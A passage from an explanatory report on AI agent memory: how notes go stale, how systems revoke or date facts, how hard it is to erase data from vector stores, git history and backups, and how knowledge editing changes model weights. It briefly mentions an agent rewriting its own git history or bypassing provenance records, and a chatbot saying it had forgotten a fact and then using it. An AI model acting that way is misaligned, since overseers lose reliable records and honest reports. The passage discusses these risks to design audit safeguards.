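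ACE's separate items didn't reliably solve the problem either. On AppWorld, ACE with access to correct answers raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 66% to 76%, slightly above the 73% it reached with full records. ACE lowered GPT-5-Mini's score from 14% to 10%, while full records raised it to 23%.

These experiments mostly concern lessons about how to do a task. For facts from conversations, Wei Zhou and colleagues compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and similarly found that each layer of abstraction discarded some information. They had one system, LightMem, store users' messages in three ways: in full, as summaries, and compressed by removing only filler and redundant words. On LongMemEval, its answers contained the expected wording 26.0% of the time with the original messages, 11.7% with summaries and 10.7% with compressed messages. On LoCoMo, the compressed messages did almost as well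 as the originals, but summaries were again much worse. These measures favor systems that keep the original wording, so they probably exaggerate the loss of meaning. They are still relevant to an auditor, who may need the exact words of a permission.

### How appended notes go out of date

An append-only log can't lose a detail through rewriting, but it also keeps notes that have become outdated. Two weeks after Bronsdon gave an agent persistent memory, the agent reported that a vendor's approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier.

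Wei Zhou and colleagues tested memory systems on LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. By their strict measure, LightMem, which only appends, answered 15.6% correctly, while a model with the conversation history in its context window scored 20.0%. The older version of Mem0, which could update and delete facts, also scored 15.6%, so being able to overwrite facts doesn't guarantee that a system will replace the right one. Zep, which keeps old facts but marks when they stopped being true, had the best result at 44.4%.

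Outdated notes can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that must choose a tool for each task. The same choice works for a while, and the agent stores it, but then the correct choice changes without warning. During this reversal, an agent with append-only memory succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

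Their remedy is to revoke a memory when new evidence contradicts it. TEPA gives each memory a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, which is the current claim. For the staging note, the key might be "wiping staging" and the value "no need to ask". New evidence with the same key either supports the value or conflicts with it. TEPA estimates how reliable the memory is from the number of supporting observations s and conflicting observations f:

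q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system revokes a memory if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them support it. A revoked memory goes into an archive that normal searches skip. A person can still inspect it there, and the system can reactivate the claim if new evidence supports it.

| Test | Append-only | Newest value replaces the old one | No memory | TEPA |
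|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools, during the reversal | 21.0% | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Real files and tools, during the reversal | 20.3% | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences, during the reversal | 13.8% | Not given | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| Direct updates of single facts | 58.3% | 89.0% | Not given | 89.0% |

Replacing the old value didn't help in the first two tests because the system that did this stored only successes. After the reversal, the agent kept repeating the old choice and failing, so it had no new success to store. In the last test, the new facts arrived as plain statements, and simple replacement worked as well as TEPA. The preferences figure is for a version of TEPA that tests new memories before using them. That version did only slightly better than having no memory, so most of its advantage over appending came from avoiding the harm appending caused.

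Yan Zhou and colleagues explain the harm with two probabilities: ξ is the chance that a search returns the outdated note, and η is the chance that the model then follows it. An append-only memory raises the error rate by at least ξη compared with a memory that has revoked the note. If the search returns the staging permission in 80% of relevant sessions and the model follows it in half of those, the agent makes the mistake in 40% of relevant sessions. When the added error exceeds the benefit from the agent's other notes, the agent would do better with no memory.

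TEPA's thresholds suit tool choices better than permissions. If the agent has wiped staging ten times without trouble, q is 11/12, or about 0.92, and it would take 25 conflicts to push it below 0.3. The rule about recent outcomes reacts faster. If it uses the last three outcomes, two failures are enough to trigger it, but those could be two destroyed databases. A developer's correction on 11 June would count as a single conflict, so with the default settings it wouldn't revoke the permission by itself. For anything irreversible, a correction from someone with authority should take effect at once.

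The 95% scores also come from favorable conditions. In the tests with reversals, a fixed program rather than a language model chose the actions, and fixed rules assigned the keys. When a fifth of the keys were wrong, TEPA's success in the simulated reversal fell to 77.7%. An agent that chose its own keys might file the permission under "wiping staging" and the news about the customer under "customer trials", and then TEPA would detect no conflict. TEPA also did worse than append-only memory on questions that combined several facts (4% against 8%) and on very long inputs (0% against 35%).

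### Keeping the log and rewriting the view

The two sets of experiments show that rewriting damages notes that are still correct, while appending leaves notes in use after they have become wrong. A system can reduce both problems by keeping a log whose entries are never changed and a separate view of the current notes, which the agent normally reads. A model can tidy the view, and if it makes a mistake, someone can rebuild the view from the log. Git does this for files, with the commits as the log and the latest version as the view.

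When Dylan Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping full records and condensing them, the agents kept the records by default and wrote few lessons. These agents generally did better than agents that had to condense everything.

In a database, the system can keep old entries and change only their status. *MoM* (2026) describes four outcomes when new information arrives about something already in memory. In the first two, the new value becomes current, and the system marks the old one as superseded or contradicted. In the third, the system leaves the old value in place but marks it as contested, with the new one as an alternative. In the fourth, it revokes the current value and returns to the previous one. The contested status would suit a vague remark that a customer might be using staging, because it would prompt the agent to ask instead of treating the remark as settled.

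A system also has to decide when to resolve a conflict. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) cites APEX-MEM, which stores everything in an append-only log and resolves conflicts only when a query arrives. This keeps a wrong decision from becoming permanent in memory. But the system could resolve the same conflict differently on two occasions, and a reviewer would need a record of each query to know which entry the agent relied on.

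### Facts with periods of validity

Zep is the best-known system that dates its facts. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a memory with several layers. The lowest contains the original messages, unchanged. A language model extracts facts from them, and the system links each fact to its source messages in both directions. Each fact has up to four dates, which for the staging example would be:

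| | Permission to wipe staging | Customer is using staging |
|---|---|---|
| Became true | 4 March | 1 June |
| Stopped being true | 1 June | |
| Entered the memory | 4 March | 11 June |
| Marked as outdated in the memory | 11 June | |

The first two rows record what *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls valid time, when something was true in the world. The other two record transaction time, when the system learned about it. The distinction helps an engineer find the fault if the agent wiped the database after its permission ended. On 5 June, the permission had been over for four days but the memory had no record of that, so the fault was that nobody had told the agent. The memory had the record from 11 June, so if the agent had wiped the database on 15 June, the engineer would look for a failure in retrieval or in the model's decision.

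All this depends on a model noticing the contradiction. Zep compares each new fact with related existing ones and, if it finds a conflict, ends the old fact on the date the new one began. As with Mem0's original design, the model might not connect the news about the customer with the permission, and so leave the permission open. Zep also gives priority to newer information. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, warn against treating every conflict this way, because there are at least three kinds:

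- The old fact was true but has changed, as when the customer arrived in June.
- The old fact was always wrong, for instance because the developer had confused two databases in March.
- Both facts are true in different circumstances, for instance if the agent may wipe staging at weekends but not on weekdays.

In the second case, an end date of 1 June would wrongly suggest that the permission had been valid until then. In the third, ending the older fact would remove a rule that still applies.

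Zep still uses a model to rewrite its summaries of people, things and groups of related facts. The design is also slow. In Wei Zhou and colleagues' tests, Zep averaged 155 seconds per query, including the time to build the memory, compared with under 4 seconds for LightMem. It had the best score on questions about changed facts but still got more than half of them wrong.

### Versions with a marker

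Another approach stores each belief as a series of versions. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), every memory has a permanent identity, and each update adds a new version linked to it. Other notes link to the identity, so these links survive when the content changes. Park (2026) presents a related system, Kumiho, in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Kumiho never changes a stored version and uses a movable tag to mark the active one. Normal searches leave out retired beliefs, but a reviewer can ask for them.

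In the staging example, version 1 would be the permission and version 2 the instruction to ask first. The tag moves from version 1 to version 2 on 11 June. If the correction was a mistake, an engineer can move the tag back without retyping or regenerating anything. A reviewer who wants to know which version was active on a past date needs a record of when the tag moved as well as the versions.

Changing one belief doesn't update others that depend on it. The agent may have concluded from the staging permission that nobody needs to back up staging. Under any of these designs, that note would remain active after the permission ended. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) addresses this with StateGraph, which tries to infer from past interactions which beliefs support others. When a belief changes, StateGraph checks the beliefs that depend on it and updates them cautiously.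 It keeps the older statements and their sources, and it can mark a change as a temporary exception, which would suit a customer trial that ends in August.

### What a reviewer can reconstruct

Suppose an engineer is investigating a wipe that took place on 5 June. What the engineer can find out depends on the design.

| Design | What was in memory on 5 June? | When did the permission end? | Which note applies now? |
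|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting without history | Lost | Unknown, unless the new note gives the date | The only one left |
| Rewriting with git | The last version committed by then | Unknown, unless a note or commit message gives the date | The one in the current file |
| Append-only log | Every entry made by then | Unknown, unless an entry gives the date | The reader has to work it out |
| Facts with periods of validity | Every fact recorded by then and not yet marked as outdated | 1 June, if the model extracted the date correctly | The one with no end date |
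| Versions with a marker | Every version made by then, and the active one if the system logged the marker's moves | Unknown, unless a version gives the date | The one with the marker |

For a small set of notes, git is probably enough if the agent makes small commits and records the session behind each one. Adding the date or condition that ends a permission would provide much of what Zep's dates do. Validity periods are more useful when an agent tracks thousands of changing facts and people often need to know what it believed at a particular time.

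These histories are reliable only if the agent can't alter them. An agent with unrestricted shell access can rewrite a git repository's history as well as its files, whether by mistake or on purpose. A company can guard against this by sending each commit to a server that accepts new commits but refuses changes to old ones. The engineer can then recover the sentence the agent read on 5 June, even if the agent has since tidied its notes.

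## Can one belief be deleted from text and vector memory?

A server that keeps every commit lets an engineer recover an old sentence, but it also makes it harder to delete one permanently. Suppose the developer's message of 11 June read, "Northgate Clinic has been using staging since 1 June, so ask before wiping it." A week later, the company learns that the trial is confidential and that the clinic wants its name out of the agent's memory. The memory now needs two different repairs. The March permission to wipe staging is false and has to be corrected, and the clinic's name has to be removed even though it is accurate.

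### Correcting, hiding and erasing

Correcting a belief means getting the agent to act on a better one. The old text can stay in a log or an archive, provided the agent no longer relies on it. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a benchmark called Memora that tests this with simulated conversations over periods of up to three months. Its score rewards answers that contain current facts and penalizes those that use outdated or deleted ones:

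score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer contains, A is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question has one criterion of each kind, and the agent answers that people should ask before wiping staging but can also wipe it without asking. Then P is 1, A is 0 and λ is 0.5, so the score is 0.5. A test that checks only for the current rule would give this answer full marks. Uddin and colleagues found that four language models and six memory systems often reused outdated information, and that the memory systems helped only slightly.

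Hiding leaves the data in place but makes a search less likely to return it. Nguyen and colleagues mention ScrapMem, which stores memories as pages of a scrapbook and gradually lowers the resolution of older ones. According to Ding and colleagues, systems more often rank unused memories lower, though the right query can still find them. Soft deletion goes further by marking an item as deleted, so that searches skip it while its data stays on disk. Only 66 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded deal with forgetting in any form.

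Erasing removes the data so that nobody can recover it from the agent's files, indexes or backups. Erasing the March permission would be wrong, because an engineer investigating an accidental wipe needs to know that the agent once had that permission. The clinic's name does need to be erased, which is much harder.

### Where one message ends up

By the time the clinic complains, the agent has had a week to use the message of 11 June. Its name might be in all these places:

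| Place | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The developer's message, and the agent's reply "Noted, Northgate Clinic is on staging" |
| Extracted fact | "Northgate Clinic is using staging" |
| Daily summary | "Learned about the Northgate trial and changed the staging rule" |
| Project profile | "Current trials: Northgate Clinic", which the agent wrote a week later from the summary |
| Vector index | An embedding of each of these texts |
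| Version history | The commits that added the fact, the summary and the profile entry |
| Backup | Last night's copy of everything above |

Deleting the developer's message removes half of the first row. The profile entry is especially easy to miss because the agent wrote it from the summary, possibly without the message in its context. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a claim in a profile can stay active after the conversation behind it is gone.

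Widely used chatbots have the same problem. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the information but later referred to it, because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to those prompts can still reveal the information. ChatGPT users have to delete a whole conversation to remove one prompt.

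Ohrimenko proposes to define deletion by provenance. Deleting a message should also delete anything the model wrote with that message in its context window, then anything it wrote with those texts in context, and so on. The later steps matter because a reply can preserve information from a message that is no longer in context. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a model with only the last five messages in its context still revealed that a user lived in Paris. The message saying so was no longer in context, but an earlier reply based on it was.

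This rule is strict, because much of what a model writes is unrelated to most of the text in its context. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces the losses by giving the model only the past messages relevant to each request. DeLLM counts a message as deleted once the model can no longer receive it, even if the data stays on disk, so using DeLLM alone may only hide the clinic's name.

In the staging example, the clinic's name and the instruction to ask before wiping arrived in the same message, so a system that follows the rule deletes both, which is dangerous. If the March permission is still in the log, it becomes the agent's only remaining guidance on staging. The developer has to repeat the instruction, without the name, before the agent does any more work on the database.

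### Deleting the original but not the summaries

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much deleted information survives in summaries. They planted random codes in conversations, let the memory system process them, deleted the codes in various ways, and checked whether the agent would still reveal them.

When the system stored full messages, deleting the codes from those messages reduced the share of codes that the agent revealed from 79% to 0% with one model and from 70% to 0% with another. The table shows the results when the system stored key facts that a model had extracted from the messages.

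| What the researchers treated | Codes recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Only the original messages | 21% | 22% |
| The original messages and the extracted facts | 0% | 0% |

Extracting key facts had already removed most of the codes, but deleting the originals left the rest in place. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to remove them from the extracted facts: rewriting the facts from the cleaned messages, deleting the code and dropping any facts left empty, and replacing the code with the marker "redacted". All three worked equally well, so reaching every copy seems to matter more than the method.

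This part of the study covered only 50 conversations, with three codes in each. Chen and colleagues also counted only exact matches, so they would have missed a secret that survived in reworded form. The 20% figure probably understates the problem for ordinary information, because a summary is more likely to keep a customer's name than a random code.

### When the user simply asks

Chen and colleagues deleted data directly, but most people would ask the agent to forget it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such requests work using BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 invented conversations containing 135 requests to forget. Some requests concerned one fact, such as a medical examination, and others a whole category, such as all financial information. Each conversation also had a version without the requests, so that a system got no credit for "forgetting"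 something it had never stored.

To pass, a system had to stop giving out the information, even in response to indirect or manipulative questions. It also had to keep unrelated facts and remain able to learn new facts of the same kind. No memory system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

Such strict scoring does not show partial success, but the separate scores were also poor. The table lists them for GPT-5.6-Luna, along with the effect a request could have on each system's store.

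| System | What a request could change | Credit for forgetting | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | Nothing, because the system stores the request like any other message | 14.7% | 67.3% |
| Mem0 | A stored fact, if the extraction step decides to delete it | 8.5% | 80.0% |
| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation, because it updates and merges entries later | 17.9% | 88.0% |
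| SimpleMem | Only the notes on the part of the conversation that contains the request | 16.1% | 82.7% |
| A-MEM | Related notes, which it can overwrite but not delete | 33.0% | 59.3% |
| LangMem | Notes that its own search happens to find | 37.9% | 20.0% |

Most requests therefore never reached the stored information. In the plain vector store, a request such as "please forget that I had a routine physical examination in December 2024" could even add another copy of the fact. LangMem was the only system with a dedicated deletion feature that ran during the conversation, and Xie and colleagues had to switch it on. Even then, it could delete only the notes its search had found, so it often left the information in place. Its results also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,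 it kept 74.0% of the unrelated facts and scored slightly higher on forgetting.

A system asked to replace a fact may give the new value without having erased the old one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none scored above 30.5% on questions designed to bring out the old value, which often remained in memory word for word. Correction without erasure may be good enough for a restaurant preference or the staging rule, but not for the clinic's name.

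Xie and colleagues didn't test an agent that keeps its notes in files. Such an agent could respond to a request by searching its folder and editing what it finds, which the systems in BEMULA had no general way to do. The agent might still miss paraphrases or delete too much. The benchmark also doesn't cover people deleting items by hand, since they could reach the memory only through the conversation.

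### What remains on disk

Deleting items by hand may remove them from every search without erasing them. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB, a common vector database, and deleted 500 with its normal delete function. Searches no longer returned those texts, but the database took up as much disk space as before. The researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from its files, practically unchanged.

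This is because the database's index links neighbouring embeddings, and searches follow those links. To remove an embedding, the database would have to repair the paths that run through it, so it marks the embedding as deleted and leaves it in the index. The index that Chakraborttii and colleagues tested in FAISS, a search library, had no delete function. A third program, Weaviate, took up more space after the deletion than before. The researchers couldn't extract Weaviate's embeddings, so their evidence that the data was still there is weaker.

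A deleted embedding is a risk while it remains on disk, because embedding inversion can turn it back into text. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the people's names exactly and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 short biographies. Some of these details might have been guessable from similar texts still in the database. They also tested 50 deleted texts whose names and places occurred nowhere else, and recovered such details from nine. They recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes full of medical shorthand, but a better inversion method could recover more from any embeddings still on disk.

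Ordinary databases leave traces as well. When a program deletes a row, the database usually marks the space as free and overwrites it only when it needs the room. Some software also keeps old text on purpose. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the topics and deleted every matching memory. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three were still in the files. Mem0's delete function copies the text of the deleted memory into a history of changes.

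### Version history and backups

Git has a similar effect by design. If someone removes the clinic's name from a file in MemFS and commits the change, the earlier versions still contain it. To erase it, an engineer has to rewrite the commit that introduced it and every later one. Git computes each commit's identifier partly from the previous commit's identifier, so all the later identifiers change too, and any session log that uses the old ones refers to commits that no longer exist.

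The engineer also has to replace every other copy of the repository, because a colleague who pushes from an old copy can bring the name back. Even in the rewritten repository, Git keeps the discarded commits on disk until a clean-up removes them. If the company's server rejects changes to old commits to guard against tampering by the agent, it will reject this change too. Ding and colleagues describe the same conflict in memory systems that keep a permanent signed record, where the feature that makes the record trustworthy also makes deletion impossible.

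Keeping the name out of the history from the start is easier. The agent's notes could call the clinic "customer 14", with the real name in a table outside the repository. Deleting the clinic's row from that table would then remove the link between the label and the name for every note and commit. This works only if the agent always uses the label, including in commit messages, and if the other details in its notes don't identify the clinic.

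Backups need a different approach because few companies can edit a single record inside an old one. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered text from a backup of a vector database as accurately as from the live files. A company can let its backups expire on schedule and keep a list of deletions to repeat if it has to restore a backup before then. The list should refer to records by number, because a list of deleted names would be another copy of the deleted information.

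### Erasing a memory by destroying its key

A system can erase a note by encrypting it and later destroying the only key. Every copy of the note then becomes unreadable, including those in backups that nobody can edit. Chakraborttii and colleagues used this method on deleted embeddings and could then recover no personal details. They warn that an ordinary database may leave the key on disk after deleting it, so the keys need special storage.

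Giving every note its own key doesn't solve the problem of derived memory. Destroying the key to the June message leaves the summary readable, because the summary has another key. Ameur and colleagues therefore designed Linera, in which the key to a derived memory depends on the keys to everything it came from:

key of a message = F(S, t)

key of a derived memory = H(keys of its parents, F(S, t))

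S is a secret master key, t is the item's own random label, F computes a key from the two, and H combines several keys into one. The parents are all the items the model had in view when it wrote the memory. To forget a message, the system changes S so that F still works for every other label but not for that one. Without the key to the message, nobody can compute the key to the summary or, in turn, the key to the profile entry, so the system doesn't have to find any of the copies.

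Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write memories about them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and examined what someone could learn from all the files and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets that left a usable trace |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| Separate keys for each item or period | 67 of 71 |
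| Linera, counting only the three most similar items as parents | 13 of 71 |
| Linera, counting everything in view as parents | 0 of 71 |

Ordinary deletion failed partly because data remained in the files. With separate keys, all 67 traces came from memories that the model had written, and 60 contained the exact secret. This share is far higher than the 20% that Chen and colleagues found, probably because the model extracted up to eight facts from each session and a new door code looks worth remembering. When Linera counted only the three most similar items as parents, no exact secret survived, but the subjects of 13 secrets did.

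As of June 2026, Ding and colleagues had found no work that could prove a deleted memory was absent from everything derived from it. Linera comes with such a proof, but the proof doesn't cover a secret that the user repeated in another message, a copy that left the system before the deletion request, or anything in the model's weights. It also assumes that the software knows everything the model saw, and an agent that reads its notes through a shell could bypass the record of parents. A backup of the old master key would also undo the erasure.

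### What Linera costs

Linera erases many harmless memories too, because the model had the forgotten message in view when it wrote them. Suppose a system forgets a random share p of all messages. Each message survives with probability 1 − p, and a derived memory survives only if all f of the messages behind it do:

probability of survival = (1 − p)ᶠ

If the system forgets 1% of messages, a memory based on 4 messages survives with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, so about 4% of such memories are lost. A memory based on 130 messages survives with probability 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27, so about 73% are lost.

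The measured losses were close to this. When the model wrote facts from four messages at a time, forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the derived memories. When it summarized whole sessions and drew on earlier summaries, each memory depended on 181.5 messages on average, and forgetting 1% erased 73.0%. The formula gives 84% for a memory with exactly that many sources, but the number of sources varied widely, and memories with few sources survived more often.

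Such losses make the agent's answers worse. Ameur and colleagues tested this using only questions whose evidence had survived. With session summaries, a score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the system forgot 1% of messages. Having the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages brought the score back to 27.9, but this required summarizing 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes. When the system processed four messages at a time instead of whole sessions, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

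Small windows therefore look better on both counts, although a model using them is more likely to copy a secret word for word. With separate keys instead of Linera, small windows would leave slightly more secrets exposed (69 instead of 67). These tests used open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may copy more or less. The formula, however, depends only on how many messages the model sees at once.

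Existing software may need changes to keep that number low. Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. When Ameur and colleagues combined Mem0 with Linera and forgot two of six messages, only 1 of 11 memories survived. In a longer test with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories survived.

Encryption also makes notes less legible, because nobody can read them in a text editor or compare two versions in Git without software that has the keys. A company might reasonably keep ordinary working notes as plain text and encrypt only those that contain personal or confidential information.

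### Facts the agent can work out again

Completely erasing a message and everything derived from it may not remove the fact it stated. Suppose nothing in the agent's memory names Northgate Clinic as the trial customer any more, but separate notes record that the customer stores patient appointments, that its data arrived from an office on Mill Road, and that a colleague visited Northgate's office on Mill Road in May. Anyone who reads all three notes can work out who the customer is.

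In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this using 456 secrets hidden in long invented conversations. Besides the messages that stated a secret, each conversation contained about eight others that supported it without stating it. None of these revealed the secret alone, but on average about 16 different combinations did. For a typical secret, deleting three well-chosen messages broke every combination, and no secret required more than five deletions.

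After each deletion, the researchers asked a model about the secret. In one test, the model used the memory system's own search, and in another, the researchers gave it all the surviving evidence. The table shows the results for a vector store of individual messages, with the range across four models.

| What the researchers deleted | Recovered with the system's own search | Recovered from all surviving evidence |
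|---|---|---|
| The messages that stated the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Those and the ten that best matched the request | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Those and ten that a model chose from the best twenty | 8–11% | 41–46% |

Testing the last version by asking the agent would overstate how much it had forgotten. The agent failed to answer for about nine secrets in ten, but its memory still contained enough to work out more than four in ten. Its search hadn't retrieved the right messages together, and a differently worded question might. Across the study's five memory designs, deleting only the direct statements left 85% to 99% of the secrets recoverable, and deleting ten more messages that a model had chosen left 39% to 76%.

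Ten deletions would have been more than enough if the systems had chosen the right messages. The main difficulty was that the supporting messages often shared no wording with the request, so the search for candidates missed them. In one case, a user wanted the agent to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The evidence included a contract, an ownership filing and a record of a dinner, and some of it ranked as low as 141st in the search. Letting the model choose from 60 candidates instead of 20 reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points in the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested this way.

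The researchers gave every secret several independent trails, so their figures don't show how often real secrets have them. Many probably have none. A password, for instance, is hard to infer from anything else, and a company can make any surviving copies harmless by changing it. Names, relationships and business deals leave more traces and are harder to change.

A false belief can return in the same way. If an engineer deletes the March permission without replacing it, the agent may still have notes that it wiped staging in April without trouble and that nobody backs the database up. It could reasonably conclude from these that wiping staging is safe. An explicit instruction to ask first gives the agent a reason to doubt that conclusion, so a correction should usually add a statement as well as remove one.

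### What a complete correction requires

The aim for the March permission is that the agent reliably acts on the new rule, while no usable copy of the clinic's name should remain anywhere. The last row of the table applies only when something needs erasing.

| Task | Text files | Vector store |
|---|---|---|
| Find every copy | Search notes, summaries and transcripts for the exact words, then have a model read the rest for paraphrases and supporting evidence | Export the stored text and do the same, including any separate history of changes |
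| Replace the belief | Change the line, and give the new rule a date and a source | Store the new rule, and withdraw the old record from normal searches |
| Repair what came from it | Edit the affected summaries and profile entries, or write them again from corrected material | Do the same, and compute a new embedding for every text that changed |
| Check the result | Give a copy of the agent the original request in a new session, and read what enters its prompt | Also run several differently worded searches and see whether the old record comes back |
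| Erase the data | Rewrite the version history in every copy, remove transcripts, and let backups expire | Build a new index from the remaining text, destroy the old files, and let backups expire |

If a background process is summarizing old transcripts while an engineer edits the notes, it can later put the old belief back. The engineer should pause any such process before editing the notes, and resume it only after correcting the transcripts or marking the relevant passages as outdated.

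With files, an engineer can do most of the deletion using ordinary tools and see the result directly. The hardest parts are finding paraphrases and cleaning the version history. With a vector store, the engineer can list the texts just as easily, but whether deleted data is erased from disk depends on how the database's makers built it. An empty search result after deletion doesn't prove the data is gone, so the engineer also needs to know whether the software ever rebuilds its index and overwrites freed space.

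A company can test its deletion procedure before anyone makes a real request. It can tell the agent about an invented customer with an unusual name, let the agent work normally for a few weeks, and then delete the customer's information. Searching every file and backup for the name will show which copies containing it the procedure missed. Someone also has to read the notes the agent wrote after hearing the name, to catch copies that no longer contain it.

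## Can one belief be corrected inside a model's weights?

In a very simple learned memory, an engineer can remove one belief exactly. The linear memory with two weights stored the staging permission as the key (1, 0) with the value 1, and the rule for the customer's trial database as the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value −1. Together they gave the weights (0.4, −0.8). To remove the permission, the engineer subtracts its key multiplied by its value:

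(0.4, −0.8) − 1 × (1, 0) = (−0.6, −0.8)

These are the weights the memory would have had if it had never stored the permission, and the customer's key again returns exactly −1.

This works only if the engineer knows both the key and the value. If they know the key but look up the value in the memory, they get 0.4 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.4 times the key gives (0, −0.8). The staging key now returns 0, as if the permission were gone, but part of it is still there and weakens the other rule, so the customer's key returns −0.64.

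In a memory that corrects its errors, as Titans does, knowing the key and value isn't enough either. The same two writes leave its weights at (0.04, −1.28). Subtracting the permission gives (−0.96, −1.28). The customer's key then returns −1.6 instead of −1, because the later write had compensated for the earlier one.

### Editing one fact

Someone reviewing a real model's weights seldom knows the keys or the values. Knowledge editing avoids part of this problem. It changes a model's weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. The engineer specifies the new answer and doesn't need to know how the model stored the old one.

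The best-known early method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model recalls a fact, they ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that it usually failed to answer "Seattle". They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal state at a time to its value from the first run. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Further tests suggested that the recall happens in the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately.

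ROME treats one of these layers as a linear memory. The key k is the layer's average internal response to the subject's name in various contexts. The value v is a vector that makes the model give the new answer, which the method finds by trial and adjustment. ROME then calculates a change to the weights W:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarizes the other keys that the layer usually receives, and the edit uses it to limit changes to their outputs. In the two-item memory, C⁻¹k for staging is (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the customer's key. To make staging return −1 ("ask first") instead of 0.4, the edit adds −1.4 × (1, −0.75) to the weights, which become (−1, 0.25). The customer's key still returns −0.4.

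A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so any edit also changes its output for some other keys. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text, which may do little to protect what the model knows about a company's other databases. The key also depends on the subject's name. A request for "a clean test environment" doesn't name the staging database, so the edit might not take effect until the agent writes the name itself.

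ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the model GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one by one.

### What else should change with the fact

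If the agent has to ask before wiping staging, it should also stop assuming that nobody needs to back staging up. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, a model that learns a footballer has moved to a new team should also update its belief about which league he plays in.

They tested ROME, MEMIT and a third method, counting only edits that had succeeded and related questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions was only 38% to 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt did better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA. When edited models failed, they usually gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer instead of repeating the old one. An engineer who checks only whether the old belief is gone would miss these errors.

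Some edits may teach little more than an association between two words. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tested nine methods, with 2,000 edits each. On one set of facts, a Llama model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. On one of the other three sets, however, no method gave the new answer to more than about 8% of negated prompts.

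In the reverse test, Wei Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to teach the Llama model negative statements such as "is not English", and it then answered "English" to 81.5% of the positive prompts. An engineer who tried to insert "staging can't be wiped without asking" might therefore strengthen the link between staging and wiping without asking. A positive statement, such as "wiping staging requires the owner's approval", is probably safer.

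Tests of the edited fact itself can also be too lenient. Many feed the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake can't affect the rest, and stop the model once its answer reaches the right length. When Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama 2, compared with about 96% on standard tests. Some models gave the right answer and then contradicted it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

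An edit can fail even when the model's final answer is correct. *CRANE* (2026), which studies models that reason about text and images, found that standard tests miss some failed edits because they don't check the model's reasoning. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that edited models, especially small ones, did much worse on questions that required several steps than on the edited fact.

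### Many edits to the same model

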